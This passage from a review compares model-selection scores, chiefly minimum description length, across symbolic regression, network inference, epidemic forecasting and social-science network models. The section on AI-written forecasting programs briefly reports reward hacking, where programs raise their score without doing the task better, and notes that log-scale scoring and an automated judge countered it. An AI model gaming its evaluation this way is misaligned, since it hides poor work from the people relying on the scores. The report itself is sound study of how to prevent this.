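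No criterion ranked the true formula first in any of the seven cases, but it was always among the first eight on MDL's list. In the exhaustive searches of Bartlett and colleagues, MDL also placed the best formula near the top but not reliably first, so *Are you sure?* treats the ranking as a way to choose formulas for closer inspection.

In the last row of the table, training error ranks the truth anywhere from 21st to 91st, but it should rank it 101st if every rival fits better. Soltani and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps they compared the rivals with the original formula and then refitted its parameters before the final ranking, which would have improved its fit. On formula 6, only 20 rivals ended up fitting better than the truth, so that test was easier than the design suggests.

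A wrong formula can still predict well. On 10,000 noise-free test points, the formulas MDL ranked highest had the lowest or nearly the lowest error for six of the seven problems. The exception was formula 6, a ratio of two polynomials, where the formulas it ranked highest were too short to follow the curve.

The opposite happened with a bootstrap method, which refits each formula to 200 simulated data sets to measure how readily it fits noise. On formula 7, the method's top choices predicted well, but it ranked the true formula 74th. Soltani and colleagues suggest that nearly equivalent formulas ranked above it. That hardly matters for forecasting, but it is a failure if the goal is to find the true law.

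All the criteria except the bootstrap also received the true noise level, which a scientist seldom knows exactly. Without it, overfitting saves more bits. For example, a formula that halves the squared error on 100 points saves 36 bits if the noise level is fixed at its true value, but 50 bits if it is estimated from the formula's own errors.

### Real data and formulas found by search

An earlier comparison by Ramlan and colleagues gave a less favourable result. According to Soltani and colleagues, the study used 20 real data sets and generated candidate formulas by genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the better formulas in a population. No criterion was reliable across the data sets. Those that mainly rewarded accuracy often overfitted, and those that favoured simplicity underfitted.

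Soltani and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference but don't determine whether either is correct. The criteria may have been based on the wrong kind of noise for the real data, or genetic programming may have produced a different sort of candidate than their own mutations did.

A larger study is relevant to both. In *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026) compared criteria on 34 problems, with 100 runs on each. For 16 problems, the data came from a known formula. The other 18 were engineering and benchmark data sets, 12 of them from the collection that Ramlan and colleagues used. Genetic programming generated the candidate formulas, and the noise level for each was estimated from that formula's own errors.

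MDL still did well. Kronberger and colleagues estimate that the formula MDL selects has an 89% chance of a lower test error than AIC's choice and a 73% chance of a lower test error than BIC's. So the good results for MDL don't depend on artificial data, mutated rivals or a known noise level. They also make genetic programming a less likely explanation for what Ramlan and colleagues found, although the way a search is run may still matter. In the larger study, the search was designed to keep the most accurate formulas at each length, so the criteria always had a full range to choose from.

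Kronberger co-wrote all three comparisons, so they are not independent. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, who devised the formula score, co-wrote the largest. A replication by researchers with no stake in the score would be stronger evidence than another comparison from the same group.

MDL's advantage was greatest when data were scarce. One planted formula used five of ten available variables. With 50 observations, the typical formula selected by AIC or BIC predicted new data far worse than guessing the average, while the typical formula selected by MDL explained about 80% of the variation. With 1,000 observations, the typical formula explained 97.6% of the variation for AIC, 99.6% for BIC and 99.5% for MDL.

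When Kronberger and colleagues added MDL's penalty for formula length to BIC, it did about as well as MDL, which had only a 52% chance of beating it. MDL's improvement over ordinary BIC therefore comes from counting operators and variables, and its more elaborate code for the parameters adds little on average. The size of the penalty remains a matter of judgement. They left constants and parameters out of the symbol count because this slightly improved the results, and larger or smaller penalties worked better on some data sets.

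AIC won on measurements from a chemical distillation tower. These were a time series that someone had shuffled before splitting it into training and test data. Neighbouring moments probably share some of their errors, so a formula that fits the errors in the training data can also do well on the test data. The noise model wrongly treats the errors as independent, but the held-out test also understates overfitting. This gives some support to the first explanation for Ramlan and colleagues' results.

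Neither Soltani's team nor Kronberger's tested cross-validation as an alternative criterion. Kronberger and colleagues point out that it can't directly score a single formula produced by a search. It can compare settings, such as the maximum length of a formula, by repeating the whole search on different parts of the data, but each repetition may find different formulas. One could instead keep a formula fixed and refit only its parameters, but the search has already used the held-out observations to find it. A fresh test set avoids this problem if enough data are available.

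### When the search pursues the score

In most of these runs, the search optimized accuracy and short length as separate goals, and MDL was used only to select the final formula. Kronberger and colleagues also tried making description length the search's only goal. The search then often converged too early on formulas that were too simple, and its results were usually worse. On one planted problem, the typical formula explained 89% of the variation, compared with 99.98% when MDL was used only for the final selection.

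The score itself may not be at fault, since a search often has to pass through longer, clumsier formulas before it can simplify them into a good one. Results also vary with the kind of formula. *Are you sure?* describes 1994 work by Iba and colleagues, who used description length to guide a search through polynomials and found that it limited the polynomials' size and improved their accuracy.

In a third arrangement, the search optimized accuracy and the MDL penalty as separate objectives. It had an estimated 89% chance of finding a shorter description than the standard search, but a 50% chance of having the lower test error. Past a certain point, a search can keep improving its compression score without improving its predictions.

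The wider literature offers few checks on these findings. The survey *Are you sure?* covers 18 papers on uncertainty in symbolic regression, only three from before 2020, and just four of the 18 calculate intervals for parameters or predictions. A ranking without intervals doesn't show whether the top formula's parameters are well determined. The survey also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results of two new Bayesian methods. The operators available in the published code didn't match those described in the papers, and after this was corrected, the methods failed to recover the planted formulas. This matters for any test with a planted formula, because leaving out operators that the formula doesn't need makes the search much easier.

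### Finding the edges of a network

Planted answers can also be networks. Someone might observe how people vote or which microbes occur together, and want to infer which pairs directly influence each other. N people or species have N(N − 1)/2 possible edges between them, and fitting all these edges gives nearly every pair a small weight because of noise.

The usual remedy is an L1 penalty, which minimises

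−log P(X | W) + λ Σ |Wᵢⱼ|,

where X is the data, Wᵢⱼ the weight of the edge between i and j, and λ the strength of the penalty. Raising λ sets more weights to exactly zero. Researchers normally choose λ by cross-validation.

*Network reconstruction via the minimum description length principle* (Peixoto, 2024) replaces the penalty with a code. The code specifies which pairs of nodes have an edge, then gives each edge a weight from a short list of shared values. The description length determines how many values are on the list. Encoding a large weight takes hardly any more bits than encoding a small one, so the method can remove weak edges without weakening strong ones.

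Peixoto illustrates the difference with a well-known network of friendships in a karate club, which has 34 members and 78 edges. He gave the edges weights of about 0.22 and simulated 1,000 steps of a process in which each member is in one of two states and tends to follow their neighbours. With λ chosen by cross-validation, the L1 method found all 78 true edges and 200 false ones. A λ eight times as large gave almost exactly the right edges, 79 in all, but reduced their average weight to 0.11, half the true value. Nobody would have had a reason to choose that λ without knowing the true network.

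### Why cross-validation keeps the false edges

The L1 penalty shrinks true weights as it removes false ones. A simplified calculation assumes that each estimated weight equals the true weight plus an independent error with standard deviation s, and that the penalty moves every estimate towards zero by an amount t, stopping at zero. It also assumes that the true weights are well above t. Of the karate club's 561 possible pairs, 483 should have no edge.

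Removing nearly all the false edges requires a t of about 3s, but this also lowers every true weight by 3s. The total squared error in the weights is smallest when t is only about 1.01s. At that value 31% of the false edges survive, or about 150, close to the 200 in Peixoto's experiment. Raising t to 3s would leave about one false edge but more than triple the total squared error. Because cross-validation selects t by predictive accuracy, it selects the small value and leaves many false edges, whose small weights do little harm to the forecasts.

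More data would reduce s, but the best t would fall in proportion, so the same share of false edges would survive. This fits Peixoto's further simulations on two real network structures, where the L1 method's networks showed no sign of approaching the true network as the data increased.

Including those 200 false edges makes the total description longer. Specifying 78 edges among 561 pairs takes about 322 bits, while specifying 278 takes about 556, plus roughly another 234 to state which edges have the small weights. On the same simplified assumptions, the false edges would shorten the encoding of the data by about 300 bits at most.

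In Peixoto's simulations, MDL did almost as well as a method that was given the true distribution of the weights, except on very small data sets, where it tended to infer no edges. This is to be expected, because MDL adds an edge only when doing so shortens the combined description of the network and the data. An empty network is therefore not evidence that nothing interacts.

MDL was also faster than the L1 method, which took 10 to 100 times as long in the simulations. One MDL fit takes 5 to 10 times as long as an L1 fit with a single value of λ, but five-fold cross-validation over 20 values of λ needs 100 L1 fits.

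The experiment counts less against cross-validation itself because the trouble comes from combining it with shrinkage. In the simplified calculation, a penalty that removed weak edges and left strong ones unchanged would predict best with almost no false edges, and cross-validation could tune it well. The comparison would have been fairer if it had included the several penalties designed to reduce shrinkage that Peixoto mentions but rejects as cumbersome.

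### Networks with no known answer

Peixoto also applied the method to 619 votes by 623 members of Brazil's lower house. The L1 method inferred 10,911 edges and MDL inferred 1,540. Many of the L1 edges are negative, as if some deputies voted directly against others. All the MDL edges are positive, so in that network the divisions come from deputies agreeing selectively with their allies.

Nobody knows the true network here, but when Peixoto cross-validated both methods, MDL predicted the held-out votes better. That is good evidence that the L1 network contains a lot of noise. It is weaker evidence that deputies never oppose each other directly, because MDL might also have dropped a few real but weak negative edges.

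The largest examples concern microbes. One data set has 4,788 samples from the human body covering 45,383 types of microbe, and another has 23,323 samples from habitats around the world covering 126,730 types. MDL inferred about 123,000 edges for the first and about 736,000 for the second. MDL was not compared with the L1 method on these data sets, because cross-validation would have taken too long at this size. The groups in the inferred networks match body sites, habitats and known biological families, so the method has found real structure.

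The individual edges, however, may not be real interactions. The model leaves out the environment, so two microbes that live in different parts of the body can appear to exclude each other although they never meet. Peixoto recognises this, and only tentatively predicts that removing one species could sometimes eliminate hundreds of others. An experiment that removed a species could test this prediction, but comparing code lengths could not.

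### How planted tests favour the score

The simulations favoured MDL in several ways. Soltani and colleagues compared each true formula only with rivals that fitted the data better, which excluded shorter formulas that fit slightly worse. Those shorter formulas are the most likely to beat the true one on a compression score. In the cosmology example of Bartlett and colleagues, θ₀x² outranked the standard formula because it was shorter, despite fitting slightly worse. The seven planted formulas therefore test how well a criterion resists overfitting, but provide much less evidence about whether it rejects a true formula for being long.

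The noise in these simulations also matched the criteria's assumptions. The regression with easy points in the previous section shows how much can go wrong when it doesn't. Peixoto's planted networks made the test easier in another way, because nearly all their edges had the same weight, and a code with a short list of shared weights describes such a network in very few bits. Networks whose weights vary widely, with many weak edges, would be a harder test.

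A pool of 100 rivals is also small. By the earlier calculation for searches, allowing for 100 candidates requires a lead of about 7 extra bits, and allowing for a million requires about 20. The genetic searches examined far more than 100 formulas, but generated them mostly by mutating and recombining random expressions.

A language model that has read a great deal of science will make different mistakes. Random mutation tends to attach useless pieces to a formula, and a charge for length catches these easily. A well-read proposer is more likely to suggest a short, respectable formula from the wrong theory. Two familiar curves that rise and level off are

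θ₀x / (θ₁ + x) and θ₀(1 − exp(θ₁x)).

In the notation of Bartlett and colleagues, the first formula takes about 16 bits and the second about 21, not counting the parameter values. Suppose the second is true, with the form 1 − exp(−x), and is measured at 100 points between x = 0 and x = 3, with noise a fifth as large as the spread of the outcomes. The best fit of the first formula is typically off by only about 0.012, so the true curve encodes the data in about 4 fewer bits on average. This saving roughly offsets the 5 extra bits its formula takes, so the two curves are about equally likely to rank first.

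A prior learned from published formulas would not necessarily help, because both curves are common in the literature. Better measurements would help, as would measurements at larger x, where the curves separate. None of these studies used rivals proposed by a language model, so it is unknown how often such near-ties occur. Researchers could find out by generating data from new formulas, which no model can have memorised, and asking several language models to explain the data. The wrong explanations would also give researchers plausible mistakes on which to test each score.

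## Evidence from epidemiology

Epidemics are a harder test than planted formulas because the data are noisy, arrive late and miss some infections. AI systems also already write epidemic models that compete with those of human experts. Epidemiologists have rarely used description length to choose between models, so much of the evidence comes from related scores.

### The models and their usual judges

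Compartmental models divide a population into groups. In the simplest one, people are susceptible, infectious or recovered, and the infectious share I changes as

dI/dt = βSI − γI,

where S is the susceptible share, β the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. If β is 0.2 per day, γ is 0.1 and 80% of people are susceptible, there are 1.6 new infections for every recovery and the epidemic grows.

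Renewal models predict new cases directly from recent ones. The expected number today is R × Λ. R is the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, and Λ is a sum of past cases, each weighted by how likely a person is to infect others after that much time. Network models specify who can infect whom. Statistical models leave out transmission. An autoregression, for example, predicts next week's count from previous weeks' counts.

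Epidemiologists compare such models using AIC, BIC and the marginal likelihood. Those who fit them by Bayesian methods also use leave-one-out cross-validation, or an approximation to it called WAIC. WAIC measures how well a model predicts the data used to fit it, then subtracts a penalty for how much the log-probability of each observation varies across the plausible parameter values.

Only the marginal likelihood corresponds to a code length. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, so it compares how well two models compress the data. A Bayes factor of 20 means that the favored model's code is 4.3 bits shorter. Results about Bayes factors, including their sensitivity to the prior, therefore apply to MDL. Results about BIC apply roughly in large samples, while those about WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation may not apply.

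*Informing policy via dynamic models*, a study of cholera in Haiti, reviewed 32 papers that drew scientific conclusions from models of the epidemic's dynamics. None had tested its model against a simple statistical benchmark with no mechanism, such as the autoregression the study itself used. Two of the study's own models used the same case reports, but their AIC values still weren't comparable because one model set its starting conditions differently.

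Forecasting competitions compare models more systematically. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) competition scored its forecasts of flu-like illness by the exponentiated logarithmic score. This is essentially a code length, since a score of 0.25 corresponds to 2 bits per forecast, but it doesn't include the length of the model. Under this score, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. Their advantage was no longer consistent after the competition switched to forecasting hospital admissions and adopted a different score. Because the target and the score changed together, the results don't show which change was responsible.

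The newer score is the weighted interval score (WIS). For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the forecaster's penalty is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval).

An 80% interval from 80 to 120 scores 40 if the outcome falls inside it and 340 if the outcome is 150. The WIS combines K such intervals with the forecast's median m:

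WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where y is the outcome. Lower is better, and the units are cases or admissions rather than bits.

### A week with 150 cases

Suppose that a model expects 100 cases in a week and 150 occur. If its noise is Poisson, the standard deviation is 10, and the week takes

−log₂(e⁻¹⁰⁰ × 100¹⁵⁰ / 150!) ≈ 20.6 bits.

The negative binomial distribution allows for clustered infections and irregular reporting. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean and k the dispersion, so with k = 10 the standard deviation is 33. Encoding the same week then takes only 8.2 bits.

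A second model describes transmission better and predicts 120 cases. The table shows both models' scores under each kind of noise, with the weighted interval score (WIS) computed from 23 quantiles.

| Expected cases | Noise | Code length (bits) | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Poisson | 20.6 | 42 |
| 100 | Negative binomial | 8.2 | 31 |
| 120 | Poisson | 9.9 | 22 |
| 120 | Negative binomial | 7.3 | 18 |

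The worse account of transmission with negative binomial noise has a shorter code length than the better account with Poisson noise, but the weighted interval score (WIS) reverses this ranking. Code length is based on log loss, which becomes very large when a forecast treats the outcome as nearly impossible. The WIS grows only in proportion to the size of the miss.

The Poisson model needs fewer bits in quieter weeks. When 100 cases are expected and exactly 100 occur, it uses 4.6 bits and the negative binomial uses 6.4, so one week like the one above cancels the bits saved over about seven quiet weeks.

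Log loss correctly penalizes a forecast that assigns almost no probability to 150 cases, but it would be a mistake to credit the saving to the transmission mechanism. A fairer comparison tries every mechanism with every plausible kind of noise. The dispersion parameter adds only about 3 bits for a year of weekly data, so there is little reason to leave it out. Yet Poisson noise is a common default in renewal models, and *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* uses it.

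The noise assumption also determines which places affect the score most. Suppose that a large state expects 10,000 cases and has 11,000, while a small one expects 100 and has 110. Under Poisson noise, the error adds about 70 bits in the large state and 0.7 in the small one. Under the negative binomial with k = 10, it adds less than 0.1 bits in either. Like the Poisson code, the ordinary WIS gives the large state more weight, because an error of 1,000 cases counts a hundred times as much as an error of 10. Calculating the WIS on the logarithms of the counts removes most of the difference.

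### How quickly transmission can change

The clearest direct uses of MDL in epidemiology concern a narrow choice within renewal models, the length of the recent window over which the user assumes the reproduction number R stayed constant. A long window smooths over real changes in R, while a short one makes noise look like change.

Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, choose the window that gives the shortest prequential code for the daily case counts. In simulated outbreaks lasting 200 days, this window also nearly minimised how often the true count fell outside the 95% prediction interval. Windows that were too long gave wrong and overconfident forecasts, while those that were too short could give reasonable forecasts even when their estimates of R fluctuated wildly. A reasonable forecast therefore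 did not guarantee a sensible account of transmission.

Their predictions follow a negative binomial distribution, which is wider than a Poisson distribution only because R is uncertain. If the model expects 100 cases and the window contains 1,000, the standard deviation is about 10.5, and an outcome of 150 still takes 19 bits to encode. A shorter window contains fewer cases, so its forecasts are wider. When reporting is irregular, the score may therefore favour a short window because of its wider forecasts, and the user may mistake irregular reporting for changes in transmission.

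In a companion paper, *Adaptive Estimation for Epidemic Renewal and Phylogenetic Skyline Models*, Parag and Donnelly (2020) divide the whole epidemic into segments with a constant R in each, and choose the number of segments by an approximation to normalised maximum likelihood. Their formulas imply that each segment adds about

½ log₂(2λR_max/π) bits,

where λ is the sum of Λ over the segment and R_max is the largest R allowed. With R_max = 10, a segment adds 6.3 bits if λ is 1,000 and 8.0 if λ is 10,000. BIC adds 3.8 bits per segment for 200 days of data, however many cases there were.

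Parag and Donnelly report that their criterion generally outperformed AIC and BIC on various selection problems, provided the user knew something about the possible range of R. Raising R_max from 10 to 40 adds one bit per segment. Choosing R_max poses the same difficulty as choosing the cap on the Poisson mean, but a milder one, because biology suggests a reasonable limit.

They also remark that MDL had not caught on in the epidemiological literature, perhaps because it is hard to compute. Another exception from the same year, *Detecting Change Signs with Differential MDL Change Statistics for COVID-19 Pandemic Analysis* (2020), uses MDL to look for early signs of an outbreak in case counts. It addresses when an epidemic changed, but not which transmission model is best.

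### A formula for the infections nobody reported

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Mattei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning mathematical models for incidence estimation during pandemics*, come closer to what an AI scientist would do. They searched for a formula to estimate how many people were really infected each day from the number of reported cases C and the share of the population tested T. They wrote true infections as

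I = C × Tⁿ,

with a negative exponent n. If 1% of people take a test and n is −0.5, there are ten infections for every reported case. Earlier work by Chiu and colleagues had given each country a constant n. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues let n depend on T and C, and searched for the formula.

They used the method of Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, who co-wrote the study. It calculates a description length of

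BIC/2 − ln P(formula),

where P is the formula's prior probability, and samples formulas with a probability that falls exponentially with this length. The method first recovered the correct formula in all 16 simulated epidemics, but there the tests and reported cases were exact functions of the infections.

The real data covered Belgium, Canada, Catalonia, Croatia, France, Hungary, India, Italy and the United Kingdom. The method learned from data for August to November 2020 and then estimated infections in December and January. In seven of the nine places, all the versions tested had a lower error than the constant exponent. In Hungary, the best version had a lower error, but some others didn't. In Canada, the constant exponent had the lowest error because the true exponent hardly changed during the test months.

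A single formula with different parameter values for each place gave a shorter total description than nine separate formulas. This is partly because a 30-bit formula takes 30 bits to state once and 270 to state nine times. The shared formula also gave more accurate estimates in the test months, which is better evidence for it. It wasn't obvious beforehand that one formula would do better on both compression and prediction, given how differently the nine places tested people.

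The study doesn't show that description length is a better judge than the alternatives. Its only baseline was the constant exponent, and it included no formulas selected by AIC or cross-validation. It also didn't test the single formula with the shortest description. The reported errors are for the median of the sampled formulas and for the formula closest to that median.

The infection counts treated as true were also estimates. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues worked backwards from deaths, using a typical delay of about 18 days and a fixed fatality rate for each place. If the assumed rate for a country were half the real one, the estimate of infections would be twice as high as it should be, and the formula would reproduce an error that no score calculated from these data could reveal. Because of the delay, estimating infections in late November also requires deaths from December, so a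 health agency could not have had this formula ready on 1 December.

Smoothing creates another problem. The study replaced each daily count with a seven-day average, so neighbouring values share six of their seven days. BIC treats the 122 training days as separate observations, although they contain roughly as much independent information as 17 weekly averages. It may therefore give a better fit several times too much weight relative to the formula's length, which would favour complicated formulas. This might help explain why Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues couldn't interpret the formulas they found. They suggest instead that formulas covering such different countries are bound to be hard to read, and they accept that the formulas may have overfitted this one period.

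### Forecasting programs written by AI

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) chooses models only by forecast score. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. A language model rewrites a program, and the system runs and scores the result. A tree search then picks which earlier program to rewrite next, favoring both programs that scored well and programs it has rarely revisited. Each search for a COVID-19 model tried 2,000 programs.

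The programs had to forecast weekly hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, for the current week and the next three. Expert teams submit such forecasts to a hub coordinated by the CDC, and the hub combines them into an ensemble. For each forecasting period of the 2024–25 season, ERA picked a program by its WIS over the previous six weeks and used it for the weeks that followed. ERA's average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble.

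Aygün and colleagues also had ERA reimplement eight of the teams' methods, combine them in pairs and try new ideas. Fourteen of the resulting strategies beat the ensemble over three weeks in April 2025, and ten of those were hybrids. The most common components were a simple average for the time of year and an autoregression on the previous six weeks. One successful hybrid combined that autoregression with a renewal model.

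The comparison covers 624 forecasts (three weeks, four horizons and 52 places), but these amount to far fewer independent tests because they all come from one short stretch of a single season. It also used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, including any corrections made after the human teams submitted their forecasts.

A real-time test removed the second problem. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025–26 season forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). An ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles, even for RSV, which had little past data. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that Google's forecasts had the best season-averaged accuracy for all three viruses. Nicholas Reich,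 who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, co-authored the study, but this is less of a concern because Google had to submit each forecast before the outcome was known.

This is strong evidence that a search guided by held-out forecasts can produce very good forecasters. It is weaker evidence that such a search can produce good explanations, and Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising a predictive model from discovering a causal mechanism. Martinson and colleagues used an automated judge to keep programs faithful to the theories they were meant to implement, which suggests that the forecast score alone did not. In retrospective tests, they also found that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the intended task better. Google Research (2026) likewise ranked its real-time forecasts by WIS on log-transformed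 values.

Other systems rely on reviewers' opinions. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes AI agents that build and simulate an epidemic model and write a paper about it for about $1.57. Language models and human experts review the quality of the results, and this review will soon cost more than producing the models.

### Would description length have chosen the same programs?

Aygün and colleagues selected programs by weighted interval score (WIS), so a definite answer would require repeating the search with another score. A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends on whether the code length includes the program's text.

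Suppose a hybrid needs 100 more lines of code than a plain autoregression. At 40 characters a line and 2 bits a character after compression, that is 8,000 bits. A season of 30 weeks in 52 places provides 1,560 counts. If the hybrid's forecasts are 10% tighter and just as well calibrated, it saves log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, on each count, which is about 240 bits a season. The autoregression therefore scores much better, and the hybrid would need more than 30 such seasons of data to offset its extra code.

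A prequential code gives a different answer. If the program exists before the weeks it forecasts, the receiver can have it in advance, so only the log losses on those weeks count, and the hybrid wins by 240 bits. This is close to what Google did, and would usually disagree with the WIS only when the two losses penalize surprises differently, as in the week with 150 cases. It would also mainly score forecasts of the next week's count, because forecasts made one, two and three weeks ahead of the same count overlap and their losses can't be added into a single code length.

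An extra 100 lines of code don't matter to a hospital planning its beds, but they do matter to someone who wants a brief account of what drives an epidemic. That person might reasonably prefer the autoregression as a description of the data, though it explains nothing about transmission either.

### Time order, corrections and policy

Cross-validation usually leaves out observations at random, which in a time series lets the model use data from after the week it is predicting. Suppose that the logarithm of weekly admissions moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 per week. Estimating a missing week from the weeks on both sides gives a typical error of 0.21. Forecasting the next week from the past gives an error of 0.3, and forecasting four weeks ahead gives 0.6. Random cross-validation would therefore make the model look almost three times as accurate as it will be at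 four weeks, and would favor models that are good at filling gaps. Leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC have the same weakness when applied to single weeks.

Rolling forecasts avoid this by fitting each model only to earlier weeks, as ERA's evaluation and Parag and Donnelly's prequential code both do. But the counts for those weeks may later be revised. One edition of CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* warned that more than 30 jurisdictions, including California and the United States as a whole, had complete reports from fewer than 80% of hospitals for the latest week. If hospitals admit 130 people one week and 150 the next, but the first report for the second week includes only 80% of its admissions, a forecaster sees a fall to 120 instead of a rise.

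In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), real-time estimates for flu and RSV differed most from the end-of-season ones near the peaks, when forecasts matter most. At those points, the real-time estimates suggested that the epidemic was still growing. A rolling test on corrected data hides this problem. The remedy is to save every version of the data and give each model only the version available on the day of its forecast. The same remedy applies when models are scored by code length.

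Policy changes are harder to handle because a lockdown or a vaccine can change the process that produces the data. A score summed over the whole epidemic may then favour a model that suited the earlier period. ERA's six-week window adapts faster, but six weeks of data are not much evidence for choosing among 2,000 programs. Forecasts can also affect policy. If a model predicts 150 admissions without new restrictions, and the government responds with restrictions that reduce the number to 100, every score in this section will penalise the model unless its forecast took the restrictions as an input.

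### Accurate forecasts from the wrong network

A model can forecast an epidemic well even if it is almost entirely wrong about who infects whom. Prasse and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Predicting Dynamics on Networks Hardly Depends on the Topology*, simulated an infection spreading through a real network of face-to-face contacts between visitors to an exhibition. Each person's probability of infection xᵢ changed as

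dxᵢ/dt = −δᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢ)xⱼ,

where δᵢ is the person's recovery rate and aᵢⱼ the rate at which person j infects person i. Prasse and Van Mieghem took 100 observations from the first fifth of the simulation, inferred the network with an L1 penalty tuned on held-out data, and used it to predict the rest.

The predictions were accurate, but the inferred links were hardly better than guesses. The area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of links and 0.5 for random guessing, was close to 0.5. The same happened with five other processes, including gene regulation and competition between species, although forecasts for one, a model of coupled oscillators, eventually failed.

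People's infection probabilities rise and fall together in a few simple patterns, so in an artificial network of 1,000 people, 1,000 observations provided at most 32 independent equations for each person's 1,000 possible incoming links. Many networks satisfy those equations and produce nearly the same future. Peixoto's method probably did better on its planted networks because random changes of state kept providing new information. Real outbreaks are random too, but epidemiologists never directly observe the infection probabilities that Prasse and Van Mieghem's method used.

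Description length can't distinguish the true network from others that fit the same data equally well, just as it can't for causal structures. Suppose Ben and Carla always have the same probability of infection, but only Carla meets Ana. A model in which Ben infects Ana has the same code length as the true model and forecasts just as well. If Carla is then vaccinated, the true model predicts that Ana's risk will fall, while the other predicts no change, so observing Ana afterwards would give the two models different scores.

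## Evidence from the social and behavioural sciences

Social scientists often want to know which groups the people in a network fall into. They commonly choose between rival groupings either by picking the one that compresses the network most, or by hiding some of the links and picking the one that best predicts the hidden links.

### Groups in a network

The standard model for this task is the stochastic block model. It puts each person in one group and assumes that the chance of a link between two people depends only on their groups. Members of a group need not be linked to each other. *Bayesian Model Selection of Stochastic Block Models* (Yan, 2016) gives the example of predators that form a group in a food web because they hunt similar prey.

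A code for the network records which group each person belongs to, the number of links within and between groups, and which pairs are linked. Suppose 100 people form two groups of 50, with 245 links inside each group and 50 between the groups. Yan's code takes about 2,468 bits if everyone is put in one group. With two groups, the links take 2,140 bits and the group memberships another 103, so the division saves 225 bits.

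BIC is harder to apply because it needs a sample size, and a network has no obvious one, since it could be the number of people, pairs or links. Yan shows that the right penalty depends on how sparse the network is. For k groups and n people, the penalty grows like k² ln n² if the number of links rises in proportion to the number of pairs, but like k² ln n³ if it rises only in proportion to the number of people. With ten groups and 1,000 people, the two penalties differ by about 500 bits, ignoring constants.

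### Predicting missing links

*Consistencies and inconsistencies between model selection and link prediction in networks* (Vallès-Català, Peixoto and colleagues, 2017) compared compression with link prediction on 25 real networks. The smallest had 115 nodes and the largest, a record of Facebook posts, had 46,952. The study used four versions of the block model, which differed in whether members of the same group could have very different numbers of links and in whether the prior was flat or nested. A nested prior collects small groups into larger ones.

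They removed 5% of the links, found the grouping that gave the shortest description of the remaining network, and measured how often the model gave a removed link a higher probability than a pair that had never been linked. They repeated this 30 to 150 times for each network.

In pairwise comparisons of model versions, the one with the shorter description predicted better 81% of the time and worse 19% of the time. For a network of airports, the same version both compressed and predicted best. For a network of film ratings, the version that compressed best predicted missing ratings less accurately than a simpler one.

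The two tests can disagree even when one of the models is true. Suppose a network has ten equal groups, half of all links fall inside groups, and each pair of groups has exactly 100 links between them. If one link between groups 3 and 7 is removed, that pair has 99 links while every other pair has 100, so the fitted model ranks the missing link below almost every other possible link between groups. The area under the curve is then 0.46, which is worse than guessing, whereas the true probabilities would give 0.70.

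A block model with an extra parameter for each person predicts better here, even though it is wrong and has a longer description. Its extra parameters fit noise, which breaks up the near-ties, so the missing link ranks at the bottom less often. In a simulation with ten true groups, choosing the model by description length also gave the right number of groups, while choosing by link prediction gave too many.

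I think the problem is more with the measure of prediction than with prediction itself. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a difference of 1% can count as much as a tenfold one. Under log loss, estimating 99 links instead of 100 would add about 0.015 bits to the loss for the missing link. Vallès-Català and colleagues don't claim that this example explains the disagreements in real networks.

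They also found that a single grouping seldom predicts best. On four real networks, averaging over many groupings from the simplest version of the model predicted missing links better than the single best grouping from any version. They recommend averaging for finding missing links, but warn that the best predictor may not be the closest to the process that produced the network. A sociologist who wants to name the groups can't use the average as easily, and should at least check whether other groupings compress the network almost as well.

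### Models with equal numbers of parameters

Psychologists have used MDL more than epidemiologists, largely because psychological models often have the same number of parameters but differ greatly in flexibility. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, point out that human data are noisy because measurements are imprecise, people differ, and the same person performs differently over time. A flexible model can fit this noise and so appear closer to the mental process than it is.

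In a model-recovery study, researchers simulate data from each of two models and count how often a criterion picks the right one. Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, began with two models of how people combine evidence from sight and hearing. If the two sources support an answer with strengths a and b, the models give the probability of that answer as

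linear integration: (a + b)/2

fuzzy logical: ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

When both strengths are 0.9, the linear model gives 0.90 and the fuzzy logical model gives 0.99. The two models have the same number of parameters, but the fuzzy logical model can produce about 6,000 times as many distinguishable patterns. MDL therefore gives it a penalty 12.6 bits larger, while AIC and BIC penalize both models equally.

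Their other test compared two models of how people sort objects into categories. In the exemplar model, people compare a new object with every example they remember, and in the prototype model, with one typical member of each category. Here the two models are almost equally flexible, and their MDL penalties differ by only 0.9 bits.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, ran similar tests on economic models and included cross-validation. In one test, simulated people stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as each of 50 lotteries. Expected utility theory explains their answers by how the value of money changes with wealth, and dual theory by how people distort probabilities. Each model had two parameters, but the two in expected utility theory have much the same effect, so that model is less flexible.

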